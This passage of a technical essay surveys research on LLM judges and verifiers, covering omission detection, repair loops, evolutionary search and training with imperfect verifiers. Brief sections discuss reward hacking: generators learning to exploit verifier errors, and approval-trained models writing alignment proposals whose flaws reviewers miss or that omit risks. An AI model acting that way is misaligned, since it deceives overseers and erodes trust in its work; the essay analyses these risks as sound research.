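Running code provides independent evidence only if the tests are independent of the model that wrote the code. These tests came with the problem statements, but a model that misreads a problem and then writes its own tests may build the same misreading into them. Similarly, a calculator would not catch the mistake in Tim's problem, because $60 minus $18 is $42 and the mistake was in reading the problem.

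Giving the judge a fresh context, without the generator's reasoning, can stop it from following the same flawed argument. But a judge with the same knowledge and tendencies as the generator may still make the same mistake. In Lu and colleagues' self-judging tests, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing, even though the judge received the problem and the proposed answer and reasoned about them separately.

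### Measuring shared errors directly

The family comparisons can't fully separate shared errors from errors that are hard for any judge to catch. A better test would have several current models each solve the same set of problems alone, then judge the other models' answers without seeing their own earlier attempts.

For each wrong answer, researchers would then compare judges that had made the same mistake when working alone with judges that had made a different one. Both groups would be judging the same answer, so its subtlety couldn't explain a difference in their judgments. A difference in ability would also be a less likely explanation, because neither group had solved the problem.

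The same data would give the error correlation for every pair of models. With 1,000 problems, the margin of error on each correlation would be roughly 0.06, small enough to distinguish a panel that can do no better than about three independent judges from one that can do no better than five. Comparing specific mistakes would require more problems, because two models don't often give the same wrong answer.

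If judges that made the same mistake as the generator accept it much more often than judges that didn't, engineers should choose judges whose errors differ from the generator's, even if they are somewhat less accurate overall. If both groups accept it equally often, a judge from another model family has no special advantage, and engineers would do better to look for more capable judges or outside evidence.

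## Whether a judge can notice what a candidate leaves out

Some errors are hard to catch because every line written is true. In the pool for Tim's streaming problem, the solution that ends in 44 leaves out Netflix. Each of its lines can still be true, since the bundle costs $16 and $60 minus $16 is $44. A judge that checks only the lines present will accept this solution. To reject it, the judge has to detect that a line about Netflix is missing.

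Other candidates can have similar gaps. A program may have no code for an empty list, a proof may skip a case, and a plan may not mention a side effect.

### Why an absence is harder to find

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical reviewer who can ask whether any item belongs in an answer and always gets the right reply. The reviewer can expose an item that doesn't belong with one question, because the item is already in the answer, but has to think of a missing item before asking about it.

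Suppose a plan for a software update has three steps: test, announce and install. A reviewer who asks only about those steps will get the same answers whether or not the plan also needs a backup. The reviewer can find out only by thinking to ask about a backup.

A judge may detect a particular gap in a candidate, but it can't confirm that nothing is missing unless it can check for every item that might belong or has some independent sign of completeness, such as the expected number of items.

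To measure how often models notice omissions, Chen and colleagues gave them lists of words that were supposed to fit a definition. Some lists were correct, some had two wrong words added, and some had two right words removed. The models could add or remove words.

| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words recovered | Unneeded additions per correct list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 1.10 |
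| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 5.46 |

The largest model recovered more missing words, but it also added about five times as many unneeded ones to lists that were already correct.

Whether two words are synonyms is a matter of opinion, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 on exact rules, such as "contains a double letter", and showed it all 15 words to choose from. It caught 94% of the wrong words and recovered 64% of the missing ones, but it also added words to 54% of the correct lists and removed words from 64% of them. After subtracting these false alarms, Chen and colleagues estimate real detection at 30 percentage points for wrong words and 9 for missing ones, and the 9 is too small to distinguish from chance. The subtraction is harsh on the score for missing words, because a needlessly added word would seldom happen to be the missing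 one. Still, GPT-5.1 added words to about half of the complete lists, so its judgment that a word is missing is weak evidence that one is.

### Finding missing lines with the original in view

Models from 2025 and earlier often failed to find omissions even when they had the full original. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. A simple program could solve all 4,302 tasks, which used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub and averaged about 5,000 tokens.

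The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of missing lines that the model listed with the share of its listed lines that were really missing. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
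| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7 | 29.5 | 23.1 | 30.4 |

No model scored above 40 on code changes, the documents most like what a judge of software would read. Scores tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing, and a candidate with a single gap is an extreme case. For the two models tested both with and without thinking, thinking improved scores by only about 8% and added about 8,000 tokens per task.

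As a control, Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines. Three models scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. This control probably exaggerates how much easier insertions are to notice than omissions. A sentence about Hogwarts stands out in a code change even to a reader who has never seen the original, while a missing line can be found only by comparing the two versions.

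The researchers suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to look up relevant parts of a text. Attention can pick out a wrong line but not a missing one, because a gap contains no text. When a marker reading "missing line" filled each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average without thinking rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. That fits the explanation, but the marker also reveals the number and location of the gaps, which would help any reader.

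### Missing facts in medical notes

A judge rarely has a complete answer to compare with the candidate's. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic case, in which the judge reads the transcript of a medical consultation and an AI-written note about it. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three published audits of such notes.

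The researchers compared complete notes with copies that had one error each. They removed a fact from 293 copies and added or altered one in 202. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, only 71 passed inspection. Most of the others failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally.

Eight versions of a simple judge scored the notes. They differed in whether the prompt mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a mark, and whether it judged once or eight times. With ties counted as half, the judges scored the flawed note below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. A best-of-N system with such a judge would perform close to chance when choosing between a complete note and one with an omission.

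Asking for completeness raised the omission figures by only 4 to 8 points. A judge from the Gemini family did somewhat better but had the same weakness. With the two prompts tested, it scored 55% and 68% on omissions and over 95% on other errors.

It helped most to have the judge first list the facts that the transcript established, then check whether each one was in the note. That turns "is anything missing?" into a series of questions about particular facts. Fox and colleagues built one system with separate calls for each stage. An automatic prompt optimiser arrived at the same procedure within a single prompt, though the prompt worked well only when the model had room to reason.

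| Judge | Flags notes with an omission | Flags complete notes | Factor by which passing raises the odds of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, marks averaged over eight calls | 8.3% | 6.5% | 1.02 |
| One prompt, eight yes/no verdicts | 42.3% | 32.1% | 1.18 |
| Separate stages: list facts, then check each | 24.6% | 2.7% | 1.29 |
| Single prompt that lists and checks, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | 1.49 |

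The last column is calculated from the two flag rates, using the odds form of precision. Even the best judge, at 1.49, is a weak filter that passes nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission. The team chose the flagging rules for the last two rows after seeing the data. On a held-out part of the data, the system with separate stages flagged 20.6% of notes with omissions and 2.1% of complete notes.

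One objection is that the test favored judges that list facts from the transcript, because the researchers built it by listing facts in the same way. The researchers reply that a cruder fact-checking recipe, with its own prompts and list, ordered about 80% of the held-out omission pairs correctly, roughly the same as their system. A physician also sided with their system on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, though the physician was one of the paper's authors.

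The eight simple judges could not reason before answering, so their near-chance results may not apply to judges that do. People also don't seem to find omissions uniquely hard to notice. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught between a quarter and a third of both omissions and factual errors.

Listing facts works here because the transcript shows what the note should contain. Tim's problem statement likewise shows what the solution should use, so a judge that listed the prices in it and checked the solution for each one would find that the $44 solution omits the $10 for Netflix. But if a program has to handle an empty list and its specification doesn't mention empty lists, a list drawn from the specification won't include that requirement.

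### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers

A solution can also reach the correct final answer with a step missing. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, Yue and Qu (2026) checked how often this happened on hard geometry problems. A version of Qwen2.5-7B with extra training wrote 16 solutions to each problem. For 195 problems with at least one correct answer, they took the highest-scoring complete solution from the largest group with that answer. GPT-5.4 then judged whether the given facts supported each step, without knowing whether the answer was correct.

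It found support for 12 of the 195 solutions, rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. The generator often invented relations or applied theorems without establishing that their conditions held. A missing condition is easy to overlook because the theorem is true and the final number is correct.

The critic may have been too strict. About 12% of its rejections concerned facts about the figure that the written description didn't settle. In a small check, a human reviewer agreed with all 20 of the critic's verdicts, but only eight were rejections. If those eight were a random sample, up to about 31% of the rejections could still be mistaken. In that case, roughly a third of the solutions might be sound, and most would still lack adequate support.

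The result is very different from Brown and colleagues' finding on GSM8K, where more than 90% of the correct solutions they read had valid reasoning. The geometry problems were much harder, and a specialised solver had failed to solve 406 of the full set of 441. Yue and Qu chose the solutions for the audit separately from their selection system, so the 6% does not measure how often the answers that system returned had sound reasoning.

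Despite their gaps, all 195 solutions would count as good examples in an outcome verifier's training data. A judge that accepted only sound reasoning would be little help in choosing among solutions. The critic also rejected all 195 wrong-answer solutions that Yue and Qu paired with the correct ones, and it gave both solutions the same rating in 177 of the 195 pairs. Such a judge may be more useful for deciding when to return no answer.

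### Criteria written before the candidates

A judge that reads the candidates first may base its idea of a complete answer on them. If most candidates omit Netflix, a solution without it can look normal. Tomihari and Ichikawa therefore have a model write its criteria from the problem statement before it sees any candidate. Each criterion specifies what to judge, what counts as evidence, and what a counterexample might look like.

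The system scores candidates on two kinds of criteria. Hard criteria are necessary for correctness and are the same for every problem in a dataset. For code, they include meeting the specification, passing the public tests and running fast enough. Soft criteria are specific to the problem and matter only when two candidates are nearly tied on the hard ones. The system multiplies a candidate's scores on the hard criteria, so one low score pulls down the overall score.

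Under this arrangement, a requirement such as "includes the price of Netflix" can only be a soft criterion, because it applies to only one problem. If a candidate omits the price, the main score reflects the omission only if the judge notices it under a general heading such as "meets the specification", which is close to asking whether anything is missing.

For each criterion, the judge divides its probability among "satisfied", "violated" and "unknown". "Unknown" is for cases where the evidence is missing, so that a lack of visible problems doesn't count as success. If the three probabilities are q_S, q_V and q_U, the verdict moves the log-odds of the criterion's score by

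w × log(q_S/q_V), where w = g × (1 − q_U) × (1 − H/log 3)

H is the entropy of the three probabilities, which is highest when they are equal. The factor g is 1 if the judge can point to evidence for its verdict and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a score starts at 0.5. A clear verdict of 90% satisfied, 5% violated and 5% unknown raises it to about 0.85. A verdict of 15% satisfied, 5% violated and 80% unknown raises it only to 0.52. Without the "unknown" option or the weighting, the same three-to-one ratio of "satisfied" to "violated" would raise it to 0.75.

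The paper's main accuracy comparison tests a whole system that also repairs candidates, so we can't tell from it how much either idea contributes. Neither idea helps when the criteria also omit the requirement, since a judge can't mark a backup as "unknown" if no criterion mentions backups.

Models can also write criteria that include requirements nobody asked for. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from descriptions of programming problems. With reasoning off, 36% of correct programs passed GPT-5.1's tests and 44% passed Claude Opus 4.8's. In a smaller comparison on 80 problems, turning reasoning on raised the share of correct programs that passed Opus's tests from 49% to 79% but didn't improve GPT-5.1's result. Few wrong programs passed, so the tests' main fault was wrong or invented requirements, not missing ones.

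Discarding every test suite that rejected a known correct program largely fixed this problem for most of the models tested, but it left only 5% to 39% of the suites. This method also requires a correct program, which the user of a generate-and-select system usually doesn't have.

### Checking claims one at a time

Some candidates are too complex to judge as a whole, but a judge can still check individual claims within them. *Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a selection method for such candidates and tests it on questions about medical images. The system collects the claims that the candidates make and records whether each candidate asserts, denies or doesn't address each claim. It can do only a limited amount of checking, so it checks the claims most likely to change the choice. One check can raise the scores of some candidates and lower those of others. If the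 evidence can't resolve a claim, no score changes.

Checking claims that candidates share can save a lot of work. If 64 candidates represent every combination of six yes/no claims, six perfect checks identify the right one, while testing whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks for a 95% chance of finding it. Real pools rarely have this structure, and Zhang and colleagues report that the method improved some selections but did not always help.

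The rule for spending the budget shows which errors the method will leave uncorrected. The value of a check is the average top score after the check minus the current top score. Suppose two candidates have scores of 0.60 and 0.55, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each result multiplies or divides a candidate's odds by 4.

- If only one candidate asserts the claim and the other denies it, the top score becomes 0.86 or 0.83. The average is 0.84, so the check is worth 0.24.
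- If both assert it, the top score becomes 0.86 or 0.27. The average is 0.57, below the current 0.60, so the system doesn't make the check.

Skipping the second check makes sense for choosing between the two candidates, because the result wouldn't change the choice. But both may be wrong, and the system won't detect this.

A judge that checks the claims in candidate reports misses a finding that every report omits. If one report mentions a fracture and another doesn't, confirming the fracture raises the first report's score. But if none of them mentions it, the judge has no claim to check. Criteria written in advance could catch the omission, but only if their writer thought to include fractures.

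### Plans and research proposals

A plan to make an advanced AI system safe has no answer key, and nobody can list everything the plan should contain. Some alignment researchers still hope to have AI systems write alignment research proposals and have people choose the good ones. Others doubt that people could tell which are good.

Optimists argue that evaluating a proposal is easier than writing one. If it weren't, researchers who found a good approach would struggle to convince anyone else to use it. Reviewers can also reject many good proposals as long as they almost never accept a bad one, because AI systems can write more. And AI assistants could point out flaws that people would miss on their own.

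The sceptics compare the number of proposals that look good with the number that are good. Suppose 2^200 possible documents would impress a reviewer and 2^100 of them describe something that works. A system that picked at random among the impressive ones would pick one that works once in 2^100 tries, on average. Selecting harder for how impressive a proposal looks wouldn't fix this, so the system would need roughly 100 bits of selection for truth from some other source.

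The best reply is that this count would imply that human research fails too. Most possible documents that would impress a reviewer are wrong, yet people do write sound proposals because they don't pick documents at random. Counting documents doesn't measure how often a particular generator writes good and bad proposals, which is what matters. Experience with hiring capable people who don't care whether their work is right might be a better guide.

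Sceptics answer that reviewers rely on the good faith of human authors. A person trying to solve the problem makes honest mistakes, many of which a careful reader can spot. A model that has learned to win approval may write proposals whose flaws are the ones reviewers miss. People can also examine how they reached a conclusion and explain it to others, while an AI system's written account may differ from the process that produced its proposal. So the dispute is more about what training has taught the generator to aim for than about how many bad proposals it makes.

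Even optimists accept that, in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is easier than doing good work. They expect the reverse in a long evaluation with well-informed critics, because a false proposal has to survive every objection. Sceptics agree that reviewers with more time will remove some bad proposals, but expect many to remain.

Both sides draw on cryptography. Recognising an attack on a cipher is usually easier than inventing one, which supports the hopeful side. But recognising that a cipher is secure requires knowing that no attack exists, and nobody can prove that for AES, a standard cipher that experts consider secure. Much of the work in designing ciphers went into discovering which attacks to look for, and this was the hard part of evaluating them.

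Searching for the highest-rated plan makes this problem worse. Suppose reviewers lower a plan's rating for each risk it mentions and don't notice the risks it leaves out. Best-of-N then favors a plan that omits a side effect over an otherwise identical plan that mentions it, even if no one intended to deceive. Training a generator on those ratings could teach it to leave risks out. Using a judge to veto plans that a system made for other reasons selects less strongly for plans that the judge mistakenly rates highly. Choosing from a small pool of plans also limits the damage, but a capable planner may consider many more plans internally than the judge sees.

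How much reviewers can check depends on the kind of research. They can rerun an experiment or verify a formal proof with a proof checker. They can't use either method on an argument that a particular safety measure would still work on a much more capable system, and the most serious flaw in that argument may be a case that nobody has considered. For such work, reviewers may have to judge how the author reached the conclusion as well as the conclusion itself.

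An experiment could test the claim about long evaluations. Researchers would choose a field where plans succeed or fail within months, then train one model on reviewers' approval and another on whether its plans worked. Reviewers who didn't know which model wrote each plan would spend an hour, a day or a month evaluating it, with and without AI critics. The researchers would then carry out a random sample of the accepted plans and record whether each failure came from something written in the plan or something missing from it. Planting flaws in plans would take less work, but it would test only the omissions the researchers could think of.

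If longer review brought the success rate of the approval-trained model's accepted plans close to the other model's, that would be good evidence that reviewers in that field can notice omissions when given enough time. If omissions still often caused failures after a month of assisted review, it would be hard to defend relying on the same process for alignment research, because reviewers there get less feedback about what they missed.

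## Whether a judge's findings can produce better candidates

A judge that detects the missing Netflix charge in the $44 solution to Tim's problem can only rank that solution lower. If the system sends the finding back to the generator, a second draft can include the missing $10 charge and reach $34, even if no candidate in the first pool did. The oracle limit still holds, but it now applies to a larger pool that includes the second draft.

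The earlier task had five requirements, and an attempt had a 30% chance of meeting each one. A judge choosing among complete candidates needed 1,232 to have a 95% chance of success. If the judge names the unmet requirements and the generator retries only those, 13 attempts are enough.

A repair can also damage parts that worked. If each retry fixes a failing part 30% of the time and breaks a working part 5% of the time, the chance that the latest draft meets all five requirements levels off at (0.30/0.35)^5, or about 46%. Keeping the best draft so far avoids this, but only if the judge can identify the best draft, so a system that repairs its candidates still depends on selection.

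### Verify, repair, reselect

Tomihari and Ichikawa built a system of this kind, called Verify-Repair-Reselect, in which one language model writes, judges and repairs the candidates. It works in five steps:

1. The model writes criteria from the problem statement before it sees any candidate.
2. It judges each candidate on each criterion, then spends further checks where they could change the ranking. Finally, it compares the top two candidates in both orders.
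3. The system goes on to repair if no candidate scores at least 0.5, or if three or more judgements on necessary criteria come back mostly "unknown". Otherwise it returns the winner.
4. The model writes three new candidates: a repair of the winner, a repair of the runner-up, and a fresh solution that takes account of how the winner might fail.
5. The system screens the new candidates, judges the survivors against the original winner under the same criteria, and returns the best.

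The repair prompt presents the judge's findings as suspicions to re-examine, so the model can ignore a false one. A new program has to compile, pass the public tests and differ from the earlier programs. The final comparison leaves out all the first candidates except the winner, so a correct program that ranked third in the first round can no longer be selected.

The table shows results on LiveCodeBench, with five initial candidates per problem and the models' extended thinking turned off. The selection-only system used Kwok and colleagues' tournament.

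| LiveCodeBench, 1,055 problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with selection only | 924 | 829 |
| Problems where all five first candidates were wrong | 117 | 215 |
| Of these, solved after repair | 18 | 7 |
| Problems where the first pool held a correct answer | 938 | 840 |
| Of these, answered wrongly by the full system | 18 | 8 |
| Correct with the full system | 938 | 839 |

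With Gemma, the system solved 15% of the problems for which the first pool contained no correct candidate, and failed on 2% of the others. The second group was eight times as large, so the gains and losses cancelled, and the full system did exactly as well as an oracle judge choosing from the first pool.

Repair did not cause all of those 18 errors. Selection without repair got 14 of the same 938 problems wrong with Gemma, and 11 of the 840 with Qwen. But in one case the Qwen system started with five correct programs and still returned a wrong one, which can only happen if repair made a correct program wrong and the second selection then chose it.

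The full system beat selection alone in nine of 16 settings (two models on eight benchmarks), tied in four and did worse in three. Most differences are tiny. A gain of 2.5 points on the AMC contest is one problem out of 40, and the largest gain, 4.0 points for Qwen on GPQA Diamond, is eight questions. Each setting had a single run.

The experiment also didn't compare the repairs with three more ordinary samples. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, its first five attempts will all fail 59% of the time, and at least one of three more attempts would then succeed 27% of the time without any feedback. The repairs also had a limit of 8,192 tokens, twice that of the first attempts. The recoveries therefore prove that the system can find a correct solution when its first pool has none, but not that the judge's findings were responsible. Giving three fresh samples the same token limit, screening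 and final comparison would separate the effect of the findings from that of the extra attempts and tokens.

### Search that builds on its best candidates

Evolutionary search repeats the cycle many times. In Novikov, Vũ and colleagues' *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the candidates are programs, which a database stores with their scores. The system picks one program to improve and several others as inspiration, then puts them in a prompt with their results. A language model proposes changes to the code, and the system applies them, runs and scores the new program, and adds it to the database if it is promising.

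This can reach programs that the generator would almost never write in one attempt. Suppose a better program needs five changes, each of which raises the score and is proposed by the model once in 100 tries. The model would propose all five together once in ten billion tries. If the system keeps each improvement as it appears, it needs about 500 tries on average. The N-fold bound applies to each round but not to the whole search.

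The saving depends heavily on the evaluator's accuracy. If it also accepts 1% of the useless changes, only about half of the accepted changes are real improvements, and all five are real about 3% of the time. Later rounds might undo some of the mistakes, but only if the evaluator detects them.

Novikov and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the user to supply a program that scores candidates automatically. For a mathematical construction, that program can check the required property and measure the result. Their system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. On a collection of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. Users can also have language models grade qualities such as simplicity, in addition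 to the program's score. The system doesn't cover tasks that need manual experiments.

Later systems also depend on a score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mostly evolves programs that search for a construction, so one call to the language model can lead to a great many search steps that each take little compute. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) looks for grids of zeros and ones that contain as many ones as possible while avoiding certain patterns, a condition that a program can check exactly. *EvoX* (2026) also changes the search strategy during the run, including which candidates go into the next prompt and what kind of change the model should attempt. Its evaluator returns a score and material such as logs, and both can shape the next attempt.

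### Search guided by a learned judge

Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, tested search without access to the true score. Their candidates were agent programs, the code that controls what a language model remembers, which tools it uses and how it recovers from failures. The agents shopped on a simulated website, where a purchase that met only some of a customer's requirements earned partial credit.

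The researchers first developed a judge on clothing purchases with known scores. The judge was a program that extracted evidence, called a language model and adjusted the result. A code-writing model improved it over 20 rounds. The researchers then froze the judge and used it to guide 40 rounds of rewriting an agent program for garden, beauty, electronics and grocery purchases. For comparison, they also used a judge with a fixed written rubric and had the code-writing model score its own programs. The table shows how the final programs did on new shopping tasks, averaged over five runs starting from a basic program.

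| Source of guidance | Average reward, out of 1 | Purchases exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Code-writing model's own scores | 0.626 | 24.8% |
| Judge with a fixed rubric | 0.701 | 37.2% |
| Judge developed on known scores | 0.792 | 50.6% |

Better final choices explain little of this difference. On the tasks used during the search, the average reward was 0.697 with the fixed rubric and 0.780 with the developed judge. An oracle choosing among all the programs from the fixed-rubric searches would have reached only 0.705. About nine tenths of the difference therefore came from the programs the two searches produced.

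One purchase shows how a judge can misdirect a search. A customer asked for an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 ft 3 in by 6 ft, and the agent bought an otherwise suitable one measuring 2 ft by 8 ft. The true reward was 0.83. The developed judge gave the same score and identified the size as the fault. The fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and also listed the price as a fault, although it was within the budget. A code-writing model that acted on the criticism of the price might have changed a part of the program that already worked.

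In a separate test, adding written diagnoses to the scores raised average reward on new tasks from 0.661 to 0.687, a small difference that Teng and colleagues treat as uncertain.

The shopping result is encouraging, but it comes from a favourable case. The scoring rule was the same for clothing and for other goods, and the judge had learned much of it as ordinary code. The judge predicted scores on new clothing purchases about as accurately without the language model as with it. A judge of research proposals would have no such rule to learn. Even for shopping, 40 rounds may be too few to reveal the over-optimisation that a longer search could cause.

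The same study shows that a perfect judge doesn't remove the generator's limits. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, the developed judge worked out the exact scoring rule from the block's position. The programs it guided covered 77% of the target on average, compared with 62% for the fixed rubric. The judge always picked the best program the search had found, so only better programs could have closed the remaining gap.

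### Merging several candidates

A model can also read several candidates and write a new one that combines their good parts. In Tim's pool, it could reach 34 by combining the correct steps of the solutions whose final answers are 44 and 42. AlphaEvolve allows this by including several earlier programs in the prompt. *CodeEvolve* (2025) makes it an explicit operation, called inspiration-based crossover.

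There is little evidence on how much merging itself contributes. *CodeEvolve* attributes its contribution to the way its components work together, and an overall result can't separate the effect of crossover from that of its other methods of changing programs. Unlike choosing a whole candidate, merging can also combine mistakes from each source, or parts that worked only in their original programs. A fair test would give the same pool and the same number of extra tokens to a merging prompt and to a prompt that repairs only the best candidate. An exact checker would then count how often each produced a correct answer from a pool with no correct candidates.

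### Training the generator on selected samples

None of these methods changes the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training. But a judge's choices can also serve as training data. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the system samples many answers, discards those the judge rejects and trains the generator to imitate the rest.

If training reproduces the filtered answers' distribution perfectly, the trained model reaches the judge's precision ceiling with a single sample. In the earlier example, the trained model would solve 69% of the time a problem that the generator solved 20% of the time, but it would still not solve a problem that the generator never solved.

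A second round with the same judge helps only if the judge now rejects some of the wrong answers it accepted before. If its verdicts were perfectly consistent, it would accept everything the new model wrote, and the generation-verification gap would be zero.

Real models behave roughly like this. Song and colleagues had Qwen-1.5 models, released in 2024, repeatedly judge their own GSM8K answers and train on the ones they accepted. The gap almost disappeared within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models of different sizes. Some of the first round's improvement came from learning the required answer format. Coverage rose when the models had a few attempts but fell when they had many, perhaps because the judge had rejected rare correct answers.

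Stroebl and colleagues warn that training uses the answers a flawed verifier wrongly accepts as examples to imitate, so a model may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. They argue for this effect but don't measure it.

Reinforcement learning makes the same kind of change in smaller steps, with new samples at each step, and it also learns from rejected answers. In a common method called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets an advantage:

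advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

### One flawed verifier, two uses

Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, used the same flawed verifiers for selection and for training. The generator was OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, and the task was GSM8K. To create the verifiers, Hou either randomly flipped a share of the verdicts from a program that checks final answers or replaced that program with a check of the answer's format.

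For selection, the untrained model wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions. For training, Hou ran 80 steps of GRPO in groups of eight and used the correct checker to measure the accuracy of single answers. Figures given in pairs come from separate runs.

| Verifier | Best-of-32 selection | Trained model, test questions | Trained model, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9% | 18.3% | 42.3% |
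| Exact | 77.2% | 44.4% | 51.7% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% | 42.1%, 45.9% | 51.6% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% | | 48.1%, 50.1% |
| Format only | 21.3% | 26.0%, 22.5% | |

An infrastructure failure prevented testing in the 30% condition, so its results come from validation questions after 60 steps. The scores in that column start much higher, apparently because the model always chose its most probable next token there instead of sampling. The columns can be compared only by the share of the possible gain that each verifier preserved. With 10% flips, selection kept 57% of its gain, and the two training runs kept 91% and 106%. With 30% flips, selection kept 14%, and the training runs kept 61% and 83%.

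Selection has to find a right answer to each question, and it does poorly on questions the model rarely gets right, because few of the answers the judge accepts are correct. Training instead combines thousands of verdicts. If a share ε of those verdicts are wrong, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one earns ε, so training still favours correct answers when ε is below one half.

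Hou argues that noise shrinks the difference in reward between correct and wrong answers, but that GRPO's division by the standard deviation exactly cancels this. That would be true if the noise scaled every reward by the same amount, but random flips also add variation. In a large group with 20% correct answers, 10% flips reduce the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong answers by about 27%, and 30% flips reduce it by about 67%. These flips weaken the signal without reversing it, and the optimiser may compensate for much of the loss because it adjusts the size of its steps.

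Systematic errors don't average out in this way. The model rewarded for passing the format check produced the right format 97% of the time but gained little accuracy. Learned judges often make systematic errors too. For example, at least six of eight judges accepted the same third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. The result for 10% random flips is therefore probably too optimistic for a learned judge that is wrong 10% of the time.

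The study is also small, with only one training run for the exact verifier. Hou cautions against comparing the absolute accuracies of selection and training because they were measured on different questions. Still, the gap between the two uses at 10% flips is large, and its explanation doesn't depend on the size of the model.

### A critic that trains with the generator

A generator trained against a fixed judge can learn to exploit the mistakes the judge misses. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) trains the judge as well. The judge, called a critic, reads an output and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a false claim or an input that a program mishandles. An outside validator then checks that point. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. Otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

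The method follows from the requirement that an output pass every relevant check. If R(c) is 1 when the output passes check c and 0 when it fails, the output passes every check exactly when the smallest R(c) is 1. Finding that minimum would normally require trying every check, which is impossible for most programs. The critic instead learns to choose a check that the output is likely to fail.

In one test, Qwen3-8B wrote eight-sentence biographies. The score was the share of the stated facts that agreed with Wikipedia.

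| Training method | Share of facts correct | Checks used |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | |
| Fixed reward model | 72.3% | |
| Check every fact | 86.7% | 439,000 |
| Adversarial critic | 88.9% | 77,000 |

The saving in checks is large, but the accuracy figures call for caution because the same tool, FactScore, validated facts during training and scored the final biographies. The model may have scored higher partly by learning FactScore's errors.

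The gains in programming were smaller. The critic-based method raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average over nine benchmark scores from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 for training that ran all the available tests. It used about a tenth as many training problems and a fortieth as many test runs.

Two further experiments show that the method depends on the validator's verdicts and on continuing to train the critic. When Wu and colleagues replaced the verdicts with random labels, a smaller model's biographies became slightly less accurate than before training. When they froze the critic, accuracy was 82.5%, a little higher than the 81.7% with a critic that kept learning. But the model achieved this by stating less, averaging about 18 correct facts per biography, compared with 22 with the learning critic and 20 before training. In programming, the frozen critic's success rate at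 exposing real bugs fell from 42% to 34% over three rounds, while the learning critic's stayed above 39%.

Training the critic therefore seems to delay over-optimisation, but it still requires a reliable check. It makes the validator's task easier, because deciding whether a program fails on an empty list is simpler than deciding whether the program is correct. Where nobody can reliably check even a single criticism, the critic and the generator would have no reliable signal to learn from.

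### New abilities, or rare outputs made common

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it has. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the original models solved more when given many. The paper concluded that training had made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, while reducing the range of problems they could solve.

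The way training works gives this view some support. If every answer in a group is wrong, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. In one of Hou's tests, the untrained model was right 0.08% of the time, so 99.4% of groups of eight would contain no correct answer. Song and colleagues also observed a fall in coverage with many attempts, which fits this view, though their models learned from their own verdicts rather than from a reliable checker.

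The main reply is that training can change a model's answers even to questions it never got right during training, because the same weights produce all its answers. A model that learns to check its arithmetic on easy problems may start to solve hard ones. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that earlier experiments were too short and too narrow to show this. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original had failed at every attempt. Coverage grew most where the original model had been weakest, but it shrank on some mathematics benchmarks, in line with the earlier finding.

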